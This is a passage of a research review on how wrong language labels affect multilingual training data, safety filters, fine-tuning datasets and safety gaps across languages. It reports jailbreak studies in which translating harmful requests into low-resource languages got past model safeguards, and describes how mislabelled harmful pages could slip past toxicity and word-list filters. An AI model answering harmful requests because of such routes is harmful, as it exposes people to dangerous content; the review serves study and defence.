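and they assume that no opening stretch of text can occur in both parts. The first few tokens then reveal whether the text is noise. Whatever the model learns about noise need not change its predictions for clean text, although it does use up some of the model's capacity. Ru and colleagues apply the same reasoning to multilingual models, in which French is a kind of noise to someone who wants English.

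That assumption is reasonable for garbled characters in a Swahili corpus, but it fails for closely related languages. A page in Nigerian Pidgin can open with words that are also English, and the model's prediction of the next word then depends on how much of each language it was trained on. The experiment also stopped at 20% noise. That is far more than the share of wrong-language text in mC4 as a whole, but in the median corpus of Caswell and colleagues' crawl, about 95% of the text was mislabeled. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring about a model's overall ability, but hardly reassuring about its ability in the worst-affected languages.

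The kind of noise mattered more than the amount. Random noise made no real difference to the models' average score on four text-classification tests, which was 71.2% after clean training and between 71.1% and 71.3% after training with the noise. Ru and colleagues also tried 5% noise drawn mostly from a narrow band of the vocabulary, so the same few thousand tokens kept recurring. This raised the loss less than random noise did, but the average test score fell to 69.8%. The drop disappeared when the team put a slightly more complex classifier on top of the model, so it may not mean much. Still, the junk in small corpora is usually repetitive, like the essay advertisements labelled as Oromo, and a low loss alone does not rule out damage.

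### Stray text that helps

Through contamination, a model can also learn a language that its developers never meant to include. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, searched the supposedly English corpora used to train three well-known models. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but in the largest corpora that was still hundreds of millions of tokens. They tested the models in about 50 languages. RoBERTa was better at labelling parts of speech in languages that had more text in its training data, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.67. The correlations were weaker for the other two models, probably in part because their tokenizers could not handle some scripts.

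Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not retrain the models without the stray text, so they could not show that it caused the effect. They thought this test was nearly impossible because the language identifiers needed to remove the text make mistakes. Even corpora for "monolingual" experiments can contain text in other languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) checked one such collection with GlotLID and found that up to 2.14% of lines in the Swahili corpus were in another language, compared with none in the English corpus.

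Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, have since tested the effect of pages that contain two languages by retraining models without them. The training data paired English with French, German or Spanish, and mixed pages made up about 2% of it. Removing them all cut average translation scores from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Scores for answering questions across languages fell by up to 10%, while scores for understanding and reasoning hardly changed. Restoring only the pages that contain translations, such as an advertisement for a Toronto flat in both French and English, raised the translation score to 20.2, while restoring only the pages that mix languages without translating raised it to 12.4.

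*Just Go Parallel* (2025) similarly found that a model translated a word better when its training data had more bilingual text containing that word. It also found that a model that saw translated text only at the start of training later lost its ability to translate.

Two studies differ on how much removing pages that mix languages without translating affects a model. *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also removed mixed pages and compared the result with a control that had the same number of substitutions. Benchmark scores fell by about five points, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 40.5 to 66.0. Shao and colleagues found much smaller effects outside translation. The two teams may have counted different pages as code-switching.

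These results suggest that strict filters could remove useful pages. A page with a Yoruba text and its English translation can have only one label, so a rule that deletes pages when too many lines disagree with their label may remove it. The loss could be serious for a language with very few translated pages, although Shao and colleagues studied only large languages. Not every kind of contamination has this benefit. For example, an English essay page in the Oromo corpus contains no Oromo for a model to connect with the English.

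### Has anyone tested labels against safety?

No published study appears to have corrupted or corrected language labels, trained models on both versions and measured refusals or harmful output. Penedo and colleagues came closest by comparing identifiers and cut-offs, but they did not measure safety.

Other researchers have changed the training text, but not the language labels, and measured safety. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) filtered out harmful pages, rewrote others in a safer context, and added examples of refusals and tags marking harmful text. The share of successful attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Pretraining text can therefore have a large effect on safety, but Maini and colleagues chose theirs for that purpose, and a page about football filed under the wrong language is a much weaker intervention.

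*MPO* (2025) presents a method of multilingual safety training. It varied the quality of the safety training examples by translating them with three models of different sizes. The results of existing methods changed considerably with translation quality, while those of the new method were more stable. But poor translation is a different fault from wrong labels, and these examples are used after pretraining. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that safety training in lower-resource languages brought little improvement and suggests that the bottleneck lies in pretraining, but it did not examine labels either.

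For a direct test, finding a suitable language is a harder problem than training the models. Shao and colleagues trained twelve models with 1.35 billion parameters each, and each took about 6,144 hours on a single A100, a common data-centre chip. A suitable language would need labels bad enough to affect a model, enough genuine text to build a clean corpus, and speakers who could judge whether a model's answers were harmful.

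## Do wrong labels let harmful pages past safety filters?

A wrong language label can let a harmful page past a safety filter only if the filter treats pages differently depending on their label and the developer keeps pages with that label. Pipelines for a single language usually discard pages labelled as other languages. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a German model for phones, describes a corpus made only of pages labelled as German, so an explicit German page labelled as Danish would never enter it. The risk is greater for models like Apertus, whose developers keep text in more than a thousand languages.

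### One classifier per language

Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained nine toxicity classifiers for Apertus. In each one, the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa turns a page into a list of numbers, and a small network trained for the page's labeled language turns those numbers into a toxicity score. Most of the training examples had ratings for five kinds of harm, which were four kinds of bias (about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability) plus violence and abuse. A text counted as toxic if any of the five ratings was above zero. Pornography is not one of the five, so an explicit page without insults or violence might score low even under the right label.

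The filter always removes 5% of a language's documents, however many are toxic. If 8% of a corpus were toxic, even a perfect classifier would leave more than a third of the toxic pages in place. If only 1% were toxic, at least four out of five deleted pages would be harmless.

The Apertus report says that the team removed toxic content from the text of 20 large languages besides English, but the nine classifiers can cover at most eight of them. The report does not explain how the team filtered the other 12 or more. The team applied no extra toxicity or quality filters to the remaining 1,790 or so languages because the amount of available text falls so quickly from one language to the next.

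A mislabelled page can therefore avoid the quality filter too. In the 20 large languages, another classifier kept only the third of pages it rated most structured and informative, and late in training only the top tenth. An explicit French page labelled as Haitian Creole would avoid both this filter and the toxicity filter. The quality filter isn't meant for safety, but it discards far more pages than the toxicity filter, so it may also stop more of the explicit ones. The team did thin out the text in smaller languages to keep all languages in proportion, which would remove some of the mislabelled explicit pages along with correctly labelled ones.

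### Word lists

A simpler kind of safety filter deletes pages that contain obscene words. The right word list depends on the page's language, because a word can be obscene in one language and ordinary in another. Applying an English list that contains "slut" to Swedish pages would delete many of them, since the word means "end" in Swedish.

The developers of mC4 used a public collection of such lists, but *mT5* does not say which list each page had to pass. The filter probably chose a list by the page's language label, judging from a later revision of the corpus. In that revision, Chung and colleagues dropped any term that had removed more than 10% of the documents in a language, and let 0.1% of the pages with listed words through. Counting removals by language makes most sense if each language had its own list. However, *mT5* describes the word filter before the language identification step,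 which could mean that every page was checked against every list, and neither paper settles the question. If the filter did depend on labels, an obscene English page labelled as Hawaiian would have been checked against a Hawaiian list or none at all.

Developers can reduce this risk by also filtering a corpus with the word list for the language most likely to contaminate it. *From Data to Device* filtered its German corpus with both German and English lists, so an English page mislabeled as German would still be checked against the English list. The filter deletes a page only if listed words make up too large a share of its text, which protects pages that contain only one such word.

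Word lists exist for many more languages than toxicity classifiers do. *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024) describes a filter for Indian languages that extends a collection of offensive words in 209 languages. The team also converted the lists into Latin letters, which many people use to type Indian languages, and used these versions for 17 languages. But FineWeb2 includes about nine times as many languages as the original collection.

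### One classifier for several languages

A harmful-content classifier that handles every language the same way does not need a language label. *WanJuanSiLu* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a web corpus in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese. The pipeline first identifies each page's language and discards pages in any other language. It then applies a blocklist of harmful sites, a list of sensitive words for each language, and a single classifier for all five languages that screens for pornography, gambling, drugs and violence. A Russian page mislabelled as Arabic would be checked against the wrong word list, but it would still go through the same classifier as a correctly labelled page.

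This classifier is not very accurate. In the team's test it found 72% of the harmful documents, and 58.9% of the documents it flagged were harmful. It wrongly flagged 6.1% of the harmless ones. Those three figures imply that about 11% of the test documents were harmful, whereas a manual inspection of the corpus before filtering found safety problems in only about 4.5%. At 4.5%, the classifier's precision would fall:

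precision = (0.045 × 0.72) ÷ (0.045 × 0.72 + 0.955 × 0.061) = 36%

Nearly two-thirds of the deleted documents would then be harmless, and about 1.4% of the remaining documents would be harmful. The average for the five languages could also hide a poor result in one of them.

*Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that removes pages that resemble pornography. The pipeline scores each page with a small language model trained on text from adult sites, and deletes the page if the model's perplexity is below 5, which means the model predicts the text well. The pipeline computes this score before it detects the language, so the filter seems not to depend on the label. It could still work unevenly across languages, because if most of the adult text used for training were in English, an explicit page in Maltese would have a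 higher perplexity and pass.

The same problem affects other multilingual classifiers. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, conclude that filtering multilingual data depends heavily on how well a detector transfers between languages. Detectors do worse in languages with little pretraining text, and text that mixes languages or uses unusual scripts can weaken them further. Developers could translate every page into English first and use the better English classifiers, but translation can hide toxic content or introduce it.

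Developers can also build a toxicity classifier for another language without collecting human ratings. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes how a large language model, Qwen2.5-32B, rated Hindi documents for toxicity. A smaller, much faster classifier then learned to reproduce those ratings and scored the whole corpus of 83 million documents. This method could help with languages that have no filter, as long as the large model can recognise toxic text in them.

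### Lists of addresses

The filters least affected by labels look only at a page's web address. Many pipelines use UT1, a set of blocklists that schools use to control internet access, sorted by themes such as adult sites, gambling and blogs. According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), people and automated searches add entries, and the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the lists two or three times a week. The adult list had about 3.7 million entries at the time. The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) checks addresses against UT1 before analyzing any text, and this check removed pages containing 0.26% of all tokens.

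FineWeb2 applies its blocklist before language identification, so a wrong label also cannot help a page from a listed adult site get through. This limits the harm from wrong labels in Apertus. But the blocklist works by address, so it can only stop sites that somebody has found. The adult spam in FineWeb2's Slovak corpus got past it.

The lists also cover some languages better than others. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that UT1 includes only some Japanese sites, so the team also blocked any site on which enough pages contained a banned expression or the name of a dating site. The team could read Japanese and choose suitable expressions, but few developers could do the same for each of a thousand languages.

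Kargaran and colleagues tag GlotCC pages with their categories in the UT1 blocklists, such as "adult", but remove none of them, mainly because the lists include harmless sites. Developers who train on GlotCC without filtering by these tags will include pages from known adult sites in every language, whether or not the language labels are right.

### How much could slip through?

In a hypothetical crawl, 100,000 documents are labelled as a small language that has no safety filter, but 90% of them are in a larger neighbouring language. If 2% of those are explicit, the corpus contains 1,800 unfiltered explicit pages in the larger language, alongside 10,000 genuine pages in the small one. The 90% is realistic for the worst corpora, since Penedo and colleagues found some with even more contamination. The 2% is a guess, and a blocklist of adult sites would probably lower it.

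Wrong labels account for only some of the 1,800 pages, because the neighbour's own filter would have missed the rest. If that filter found 72% of explicit pages, as the WanJuanSiLu classifier did, it would have removed about 1,300 and missed the other 500.

Filters meant to improve language data can also improve safety by removing mislabeled harmful pages. If FineWeb2's marker-word filter removed explicit pages as often as it removed wrong-language documents from the Gilaki and Moroccan Arabic samples, about 100 to 660 of the 1,800 explicit pages would remain.

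The effect of the remaining pages depends partly on how often the model trains on them. Suppose the neighbour's corpus has a billion documents, 2% of them explicit, and its filter again misses 28% of those. That leaves 5.6 million explicit pages under the correct label, so the 1,800 extra ones add only 0.03%. But with mT5's exponent of 0.3, as in the earlier sampling example, the model trains on each page in the small corpus about 630 times as often as each page in the large one. The 1,800 pages then count as much as 1.1 million pages in the large corpus, which increases the model's exposure to explicit pages by about a fifth. The Apertus team kept languages in their natural proportions, so its pretraining data would not have this boost.

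The escaped pages also do little to explain weak refusals in the small language, because they are written in a different one. Explicit French pages mislabelled as Haitian Creole mainly teach a model explicit French. They could affect its behaviour in a closely related language, since models carry over some of what they learn between languages, but the effect should be weaker when the two languages have little in common. If 2% of the 10,000 pages that really are in the small language were also explicit, another 200 explicit pages would reach the model in that language. Better language identification would not remove them, because they are already labelled correctly.

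More exposure to harmful text does not always make a model less safe. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) cites an experiment in which removing toxic text from pretraining data made models worse at classifying toxicity. A model that has seen some harmful text in a language may be better at recognising harmful requests in that language.

Wrong labels could plausibly let harmful pages past a filter, but no published study appears to have counted the pages that escaped this way. Audits have found explicit text in some small corpora, but a count of explicit lines doesn't show how many a filter would have caught under the right label.

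Researchers could measure this without training a model. FineWeb2 is public, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues have released their toxicity classifiers. A team could collect the French pages mislabelled as smaller languages, score them with the French classifier and count those above the cut-off used for the French corpus. French readers could then check how many of those pages are harmful. This would be easier than most audits of small languages, because the reviewers would only need to know French.

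For many widely used models, outsiders can't tell whether the filters depend on language labels. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and training methods. They list GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, all from 2023 or 2024, among the models whose reports mention no filter for harmful pretraining text. Other reports described their filters only in general terms, and the researchers found that developers became less open about them over time.

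### Harmless pages that filters remove

Safety filters also remove harmless pages. In C4, the English corpus that mC4 extends to other languages, the bad-word filter removed 42% of the documents closest to African American English and 32% of those closest to Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned these dialects, so the categories are rough, but the differences are large. These pages are all in English, so wrong language labels didn't cause the differences. The filter treated the words on its list as offensive regardless of who used them or why.

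Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on English pages from a 2024 crawl. They found the people named in each page, looked up their gender and origin in a database, and measured how many mentions of each group the filters removed. These are the results for five of the filters:

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
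| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| fastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The researchers conclude that filtering affects women most. This is true of the toxicity filters in the table, but the two quality filters removed far more mentions overall, and they removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of the mentions of women. The counts also don't show how many of the deleted passages were harmless, and the study covers only English.

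A wrong label can add to these errors. Dan and colleagues warn that detectors can mistake dialect words, local idioms and reclaimed slurs for toxic language. If an identifier labels a page in Nigerian Pidgin as English, it will be scored by an English classifier that may not have been trained on any Pidgin. In Apertus, a Galician page labelled as Portuguese would have to fall outside the top 5% of Portuguese toxicity scores and rank in the top third of Portuguese pages for quality, though the quality classifier may well give it a lower score for unfamiliar words. Neither filter would apply if the page were labelled correctly.

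Address lists can wrongly remove whole sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that a list of 4.6 million banned addresses matched 0.73% of 832 million pages. The team checked every address that matched more than 4,000 pages and found pop-culture news sites and blogging platforms among them. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant share of the pages it blocked. The Japanese team's blocklist also includes many harmless sites, because the team preferred to block too much rather than too little.

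A small language may have most of its informal writing on one or two blogging platforms, so losing one can affect its corpus much more than it would a large language's. Checking a list's most frequent matches, as the RefinedWeb team did, would not reveal this loss, because a site with 500 pages in a small language would fall below the 4,000-page threshold.

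## How do language labels affect fine-tuning data?

A fine-tuning dataset may have only a few hundred examples in a small language, so wrong labels too few to matter much in a web crawl could affect a large share of them. Developers use language labels at this stage to choose conversations from chat logs, fill quotas for each language and sort translated examples by language. At least one safety filter for fine-tuning data also requires the language of each example to be identified.

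### Tags on chat logs

Much public fine-tuning data starts as conversations with chatbots. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains a million conversations between users and 25 models. Each conversation has a language label from Polyglot, a software package that relies on CLD2, and the labels include 154 languages. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Each turn (a user's message and the answer) has a language label from a different tool, lingua-py.

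The two tools give nearly the same figure for English. Zhao and colleagues put English at 78.0% of the turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), the dataset's own tags mark 777,453 conversations, or 77.7%, as English. But Zhao and colleagues list only 65 languages, less than half of the original 154, probably in part because they counted only languages that appeared in more than 100 user prompts.

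A language could pass even that threshold without any user having written in it. WildChat has about 2.6 million turns. If lingua-py mislabelled 1% of them and the errors were spread evenly across the 68 languages that passed, each label would receive about 390 wrong turns, enough to pass the threshold.

No published study appears to have measured the error rate of either set of tags, but chat is hard to label, partly because messages are short. *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) gives the example of "No", which could be English, Spanish or Italian. More training data would not help, because only the preceding question shows which language the speaker is using. A classifier can use that question when tagging a whole conversation but may not when tagging a single turn.

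Tests on tweets roughly indicate how well identifiers handle informal messages. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested eight identifiers in *DIVERS-Bench*, but not Polyglot or lingua-py. GlotLID's F1 fell from 93.3 on professionally translated sentences to 71.8 on tweets, and fastText's fell from 85.6 to 71.1. The tweets are in a handful of languages with a fair amount of digital text, so the results don't show how identifiers perform on languages with little. GlotLID scored even lower, 64.6, on a third test, SMOL. Much of that drop comes from missing labels, since GlotLID scored 87.1 on the SMOL languages it has labels for. Ojo and colleagues treat the 64.6 as evidence about informal text, but SMOL consists of professional translations.

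Training on single words as well as sentences can help identify the language of very short texts. Radoła and colleagues trained an identifier for 125 languages this way. Its F1 was 0.14 higher than GlotLID's on texts of six to ten characters, and it did no worse on longer ones.

Language identifiers still struggle with messages that mix languages. Ojo and colleagues took each identifier's top two labels, so that a dominant language could not push the other below a cut-off. Even so, the best result was both languages identified in only 16% of sentences mixing Basque and Spanish, and most results were close to zero. *Lost in Translation* (2026) avoids the problem by discarding mixed-language prompts, keeping only those in which fastText assigns every sentence to the same language with confidence above 0.6. A safety dataset built this way would contain few examples of the mixed language that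 many people use in chat.

People can check the language labels in a small dataset. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini labelled each chat message and the researchers corrected its mistakes. Many messages were still too short for the researchers to tell Papiamentu from Papiamento, two regional spelling standards of the same Caribbean creole.

### Filters, quotas and translations

As in pretraining, wrong language tags do no harm if the developer ignores them. For example, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the raw WildChat conversations.

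Mislabeling one non-English language as another has little effect on English-only filters, which remove a Hausa conversation whether it is tagged as Hausa or Somali. Such filters are common in research on chat logs. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes one that cut a later version of WildChat from 2,110,103 conversations to 1,016,665.

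Filtering fine-tuning data for English seems to remove little genuine English. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applied an English filter and some format checks to HH-RLHF, an English-only collection of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, and kept 99.7% of the records. The filter mainly affects other languages, which it removes even when they are labeled correctly. A conversation in Nigerian Pidgin might remain, but only if the identifier mistook it for English.

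Quotas are more vulnerable to labeling errors. Suppose a developer wants 500 Hausa examples from a log of a million conversations, of which 200 are in Hausa. An identifier with 90% recall finds 180 of them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, which was GlotLID's average in the tweet test, it also labels about 1,000 other conversations as Hausa. A random 500 from this pool would include about 76 in Hausa, but all 500 would count toward the quota. The false positive rate could be much lower for a language that resembles no other, but the developer would have to read the examples to find out.

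Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used this kind of sampling to build the preference dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They chose the multilingual prompts by language from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and aimed to match each language's share of the collection. About 30% of the examples are in Chinese and 10% in French. Zhao and colleagues, however, found ten times as much French as Chinese in ShareGPT. The two teams may have used different versions of the collection, so the difference doesn't show that either set of labels is wrong.

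For Wang and colleagues' preference dataset, fluent readers compared the answers and were told to penalise any in an unexpected language. They would probably have noticed mislabelled prompts too. But the 8,063 multilingual examples cover only 13 widely used languages, with the fewest, about 170, in Indonesian. Of the eight earlier preference datasets they compare with theirs, only Open Assistant is multilingual. These datasets therefore have no examples to mislabel for most low-resource languages. Wang and colleagues also removed potentially unsafe prompts, so a model would learn little from their dataset about refusing harmful requests in any language.

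Developers label translated examples with the language they asked for, so the label is wrong if the translation fails. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes 80,000 chat examples that the team translated from English into Slovene and filtered by the ratio between the lengths of the original and the translation. The filter can catch a truncated answer, but English text that the translator copied unchanged has a ratio of one and could pass, as could a translation into Croatian. A language identifier would be a useful second check, at least against copied English.

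The same project shows that the language mix in fine-tuning data can change a model's behaviour. An early version of the model answered in Slovene even when users wrote in English. The team added about 20,000 English examples to correct this.

### A safety filter that needs the language

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples look harmless. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents MMSAFE, a filter meant to find such examples before training. It uses numbers computed inside the model that the developer plans to fine-tune. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token into a new list of numbers. An earlier method, LARF, evaluates examples using the numbers from a single layer. MMSAFE uses one layer for all languages and two more for each language it covers.

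To find these layers, Li and colleagues gave the model 2,000 harmful requests in each of 18 languages. They made one layer's contribution 20% weaker, counted the refusals, then made it 20% stronger and counted again. The sensitivity of layer l for language m is the difference:

sensitivity(l, m) = |refusals with l strengthened − refusals with l weakened|

The layer with the highest total sensitivity across all languages becomes the shared layer. Each language also gets the two remaining layers that are most sensitive for that language. In Llama 3.1, the shared layer is layer 8, and the language-specific layers are 12 and 14 for Japanese and 18 and 19 for Dutch.

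The team then collected 800 safe and 800 unsafe pairs of questions and answers in each of the 18 languages. At each chosen layer, they averaged the numbers for the safe pairs into one reference point and those for the unsafe pairs into another. A candidate example x gets a score at layer l based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

s(l, x) = similarity to the unsafe reference − similarity to the safe reference

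The overall score is

s(x) = s(shared) + λ × s(specific)

where s(specific) is the average score at the language's own two layers, and λ is 1 in the main experiments. MMSAFE ranks all the candidates and keeps the 20% with the lowest scores. The highest-scoring examples were often fictional stories about crime or disasters rather than openly harmful text. Fine-tuning on the top 20% of one dataset produced substantially more unsafe answers than fine-tuning on the bottom 20%, in all four models.

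Li and colleagues tested the filter on two pools of about 200,000 examples each. One was the Aya Dataset, with general instructions in 65 languages. The other was the part of Nemotron-Safety-Guard-v3, a safety dataset in 12 languages, that its makers had labelled safe. After fine-tuning, the models answered prompts from three multilingual safety tests, and a classifier counted the harmful answers. The table gives these counts as a percentage of the count after training on a random 20%, averaged over both pools and all three tests:

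| Model | LARF, one layer | MMSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.4% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.9% | 41.1% |

Compared with random selection, MMSAFE reduced harmful answers by 60.7% on average and LARF by 54.7%. Across the 24 combinations of model, pool and test, MMSAFE had fewer harmful answers than LARF in 15, more in eight, and the same number in one. MMSAFE's clearest gains were on the Qwen models. Scores on mathematics, coding and multilingual understanding changed little or improved slightly after fine-tuning.

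The counts of unsafe answers look fairly reliable. In samples of 1,200 answers per model, human annotators and three automatic methods found similar numbers of unsafe answers and ranked the models in the same order. But the annotators read translations, so they could have missed harm that depends on the original wording.

### What would a wrong tag do to the filter?

MMSAFE needs the example's language to choose the two specific layers. For languages outside the 18, it uses the shared layer alone. At least 47 of the 65 languages in the Aya Dataset are outside the 18, including every African language in the dataset except Arabic. For these languages, the filter loses any benefit from the specific layers, even if every tag is correct.

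Averaging the published results for each pool gives a reduction in harmful answers of about 39% for Aya and 82% for Nemotron. Nemotron also supplied some of the reference pairs, which would make its examples easier to judge. This is a more likely reason for the gap than the uncovered languages in Aya, because LARF, which never uses the language, shows a similar gap, with reductions of 34% for Aya and 75% for Nemotron.

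Li and colleagues did not test wrong language tags, but their choice of layers suggests that some errors would be harmless. In Llama 3.1, they selected layers 10 and 15 for Spanish, French and Portuguese, so labelling a Spanish example as Portuguese would not change its score. In Qwen3 8B, the same mistake would change one of the two layers used to score the example.

Confusing a covered language with an uncovered one could matter more, because it adds a term to the score or removes one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the filter keeps the lowest 20% of scores, which are those below −0.07. A Galician example scores −0.05 at the shared layer. Galician is not covered, so that is its total, and the filter drops it. If the same example is mislabelled as Portuguese and scores −0.04 at the Portuguese layers, its total is −0.09 and the filter keeps it. If most harmless examples have negative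 scores, this rule would favour covered languages even when every label is correct, and leave less fine-tuning data in the others.

The closest available test of wrong tags involves a different method, LACE, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond the Final Layer*. LACE aims to improve calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. For each language, LACE picks the layers that give the best-calibrated confidence and averages them. On a multiple-choice test in 15 languages, it lowered the average calibration error from 22.4 to 6.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and from 24.4 to 11.4 for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model.

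The team then replaced the language tags of some test questions with random wrong ones:

| Model | Rise in error, 10% of tags wrong | Rise in error, 20% of tags wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 points | 0.33 points |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.18 points | 0.65 points |

These losses are far smaller than the gains from LACE. Zhou and colleagues explain that LACE averages several layers and that different languages' layers overlap, so a wrong tag still leads to a reasonable choice. MMSAFE has some of the same protection because its shared layer never changes, but it uses only two specific layers per language.

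The experiment did not measure safety. Zhou and colleagues consider 20% a conservative upper limit on the error rate, citing CommonLID for the claim that identifiers are more than 90% accurate on sentences. But Ortiz Suarez and colleagues found much lower scores on that benchmark's web text. Real errors are also less evenly spread than the experiment's and concentrate in particular languages. If a language supplied 2% of a dataset and every one of its examples had the wrong tag, the overall error rate could still be far below 20%.

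A filter might also choose layers without a language tag. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to pick a layer based on the pattern of confidence across all layers. Its calibration error nearly matched that of LACE on mathematics problems (19.3 points, compared with 19.1 for LACE) but was higher on general questions (23.5, compared with 20.8). Nobody appears to have tried this for safety filtering.

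Testing MMSAFE with wrong tags would take fairly little compute. Li and colleagues report that finding the layers, fine-tuning and evaluation took about 100 GPU-hours in total, and the layers and reference points can be reused. A team could give Galician examples Portuguese tags, or copy an identifier's errors on real chat messages, then run the filter again and count the harmful answers in each language.

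## How much less safe are models in low-resource languages?

Published estimates range from no safety gap to one model complying with more than four in five harmful requests in Yoruba. Much of this spread comes from differences in how researchers translate the requests and judge the answers.

The first studies, published in 2023, found large gaps. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reports that translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages with Google Translate raised the chance of getting past GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *All Languages Matter* tested four models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2, on a new test set called XSafety and found them much less safe outside English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, which researchers still use. Developers have since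 replaced all of these models.

### Counting only failures that English prevents

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. A model that gives a harmful answer in both English and Hausa has a safety problem, but not a language gap. Migone therefore counts a translated request only if the model answered the English version safely:

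bypass rate = requests answered safely in English but unsafely in the other language ÷ requests answered safely in English

The models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Each model's failures were concentrated in broadly the same language families. In an earlier release, Migone's employer, Welo Data (2026), named the Niger-Congo family (which includes Yoruba and Swahili) and the Nilo-Saharan family as the worst affected. The company sells multilingual training data, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

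A bypass rate can be well above zero even if a model is equally safe in every language. Suppose a model answers any harmful request unsafely 20% of the time, at random, in every language. Of the requests it answered safely in English, it would answer 20% unsafely in translation, which is a bypass rate of 20%. Repeating the requests in English would show how much of a bypass rate is due to chance. The rate also leaves out requests that a model answers unsafely in English but safely in translation, so it cannot show that a language is safer than English.

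The choice of which requests to count also affects which model looks best. Migone used the same responses to calculate the rates in three ways that should all estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. One likely reason is that the requests counted differ from model to model. Suppose model A answers all of 100 requests safely in English and 30 of them unsafely in Hausa. Model B answers only the 60 easiest safely in English, and in Hausa it gives unsafe answers to 12 of those 60 and to all of the other 40. If we count only the requests each model answered safely in English, model B's bypass rate is 20% and model A's is 30%, even though model B gave 52 unsafe answers in Hausa and model A gave 30.

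Bad translations also complicate the comparison. Migone found that the ranking of language families was confounded with how often the translations came out degenerate, so a family may look unsafe partly because its requests were garbled. But the ranking also varied somewhat between models, and this variation remained after every control Migone applied, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

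### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a much less uniform pattern. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, many of them small or older versions such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each model at up to four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations, and gave each configuration every MultiJail prompt ten times. GPT-5.2 judged the 1.9 million responses.

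Across the 61 configurations, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%. Grok had the highest rates, and English was the least safe language overall. English had the highest unsafe rate in 22 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. The Grok configurations averaged 22.0% unsafe responses in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict.

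The 22 configurations are not fully independent, because one model can supply four of them. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. The team repeated the test on part of XSafety, and English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. But eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern, and eight GPT configurations that hadn't shown it before now did. The pattern is therefore not specific to MultiJail, but which models show it depends on the prompts.

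A rate of unsafe answers doesn't show why a model failed, so Zhang and colleagues used a statistical method from exam research called item response theory. In an exam, a student's chance of answering correctly depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the student is a model, the question is a harmful prompt, and a correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(a × [(r + d) − (b + g + t)])

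The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0 and 73% for 1. The other symbols are:

- r, the model's general robustness
- d, how much safer or less safe this model is in this language than in English
- b, the prompt's difficulty in English
- g, the difficulty that the language adds for all models and prompts
- t, the extra difficulty of this particular prompt in this language
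- a, how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

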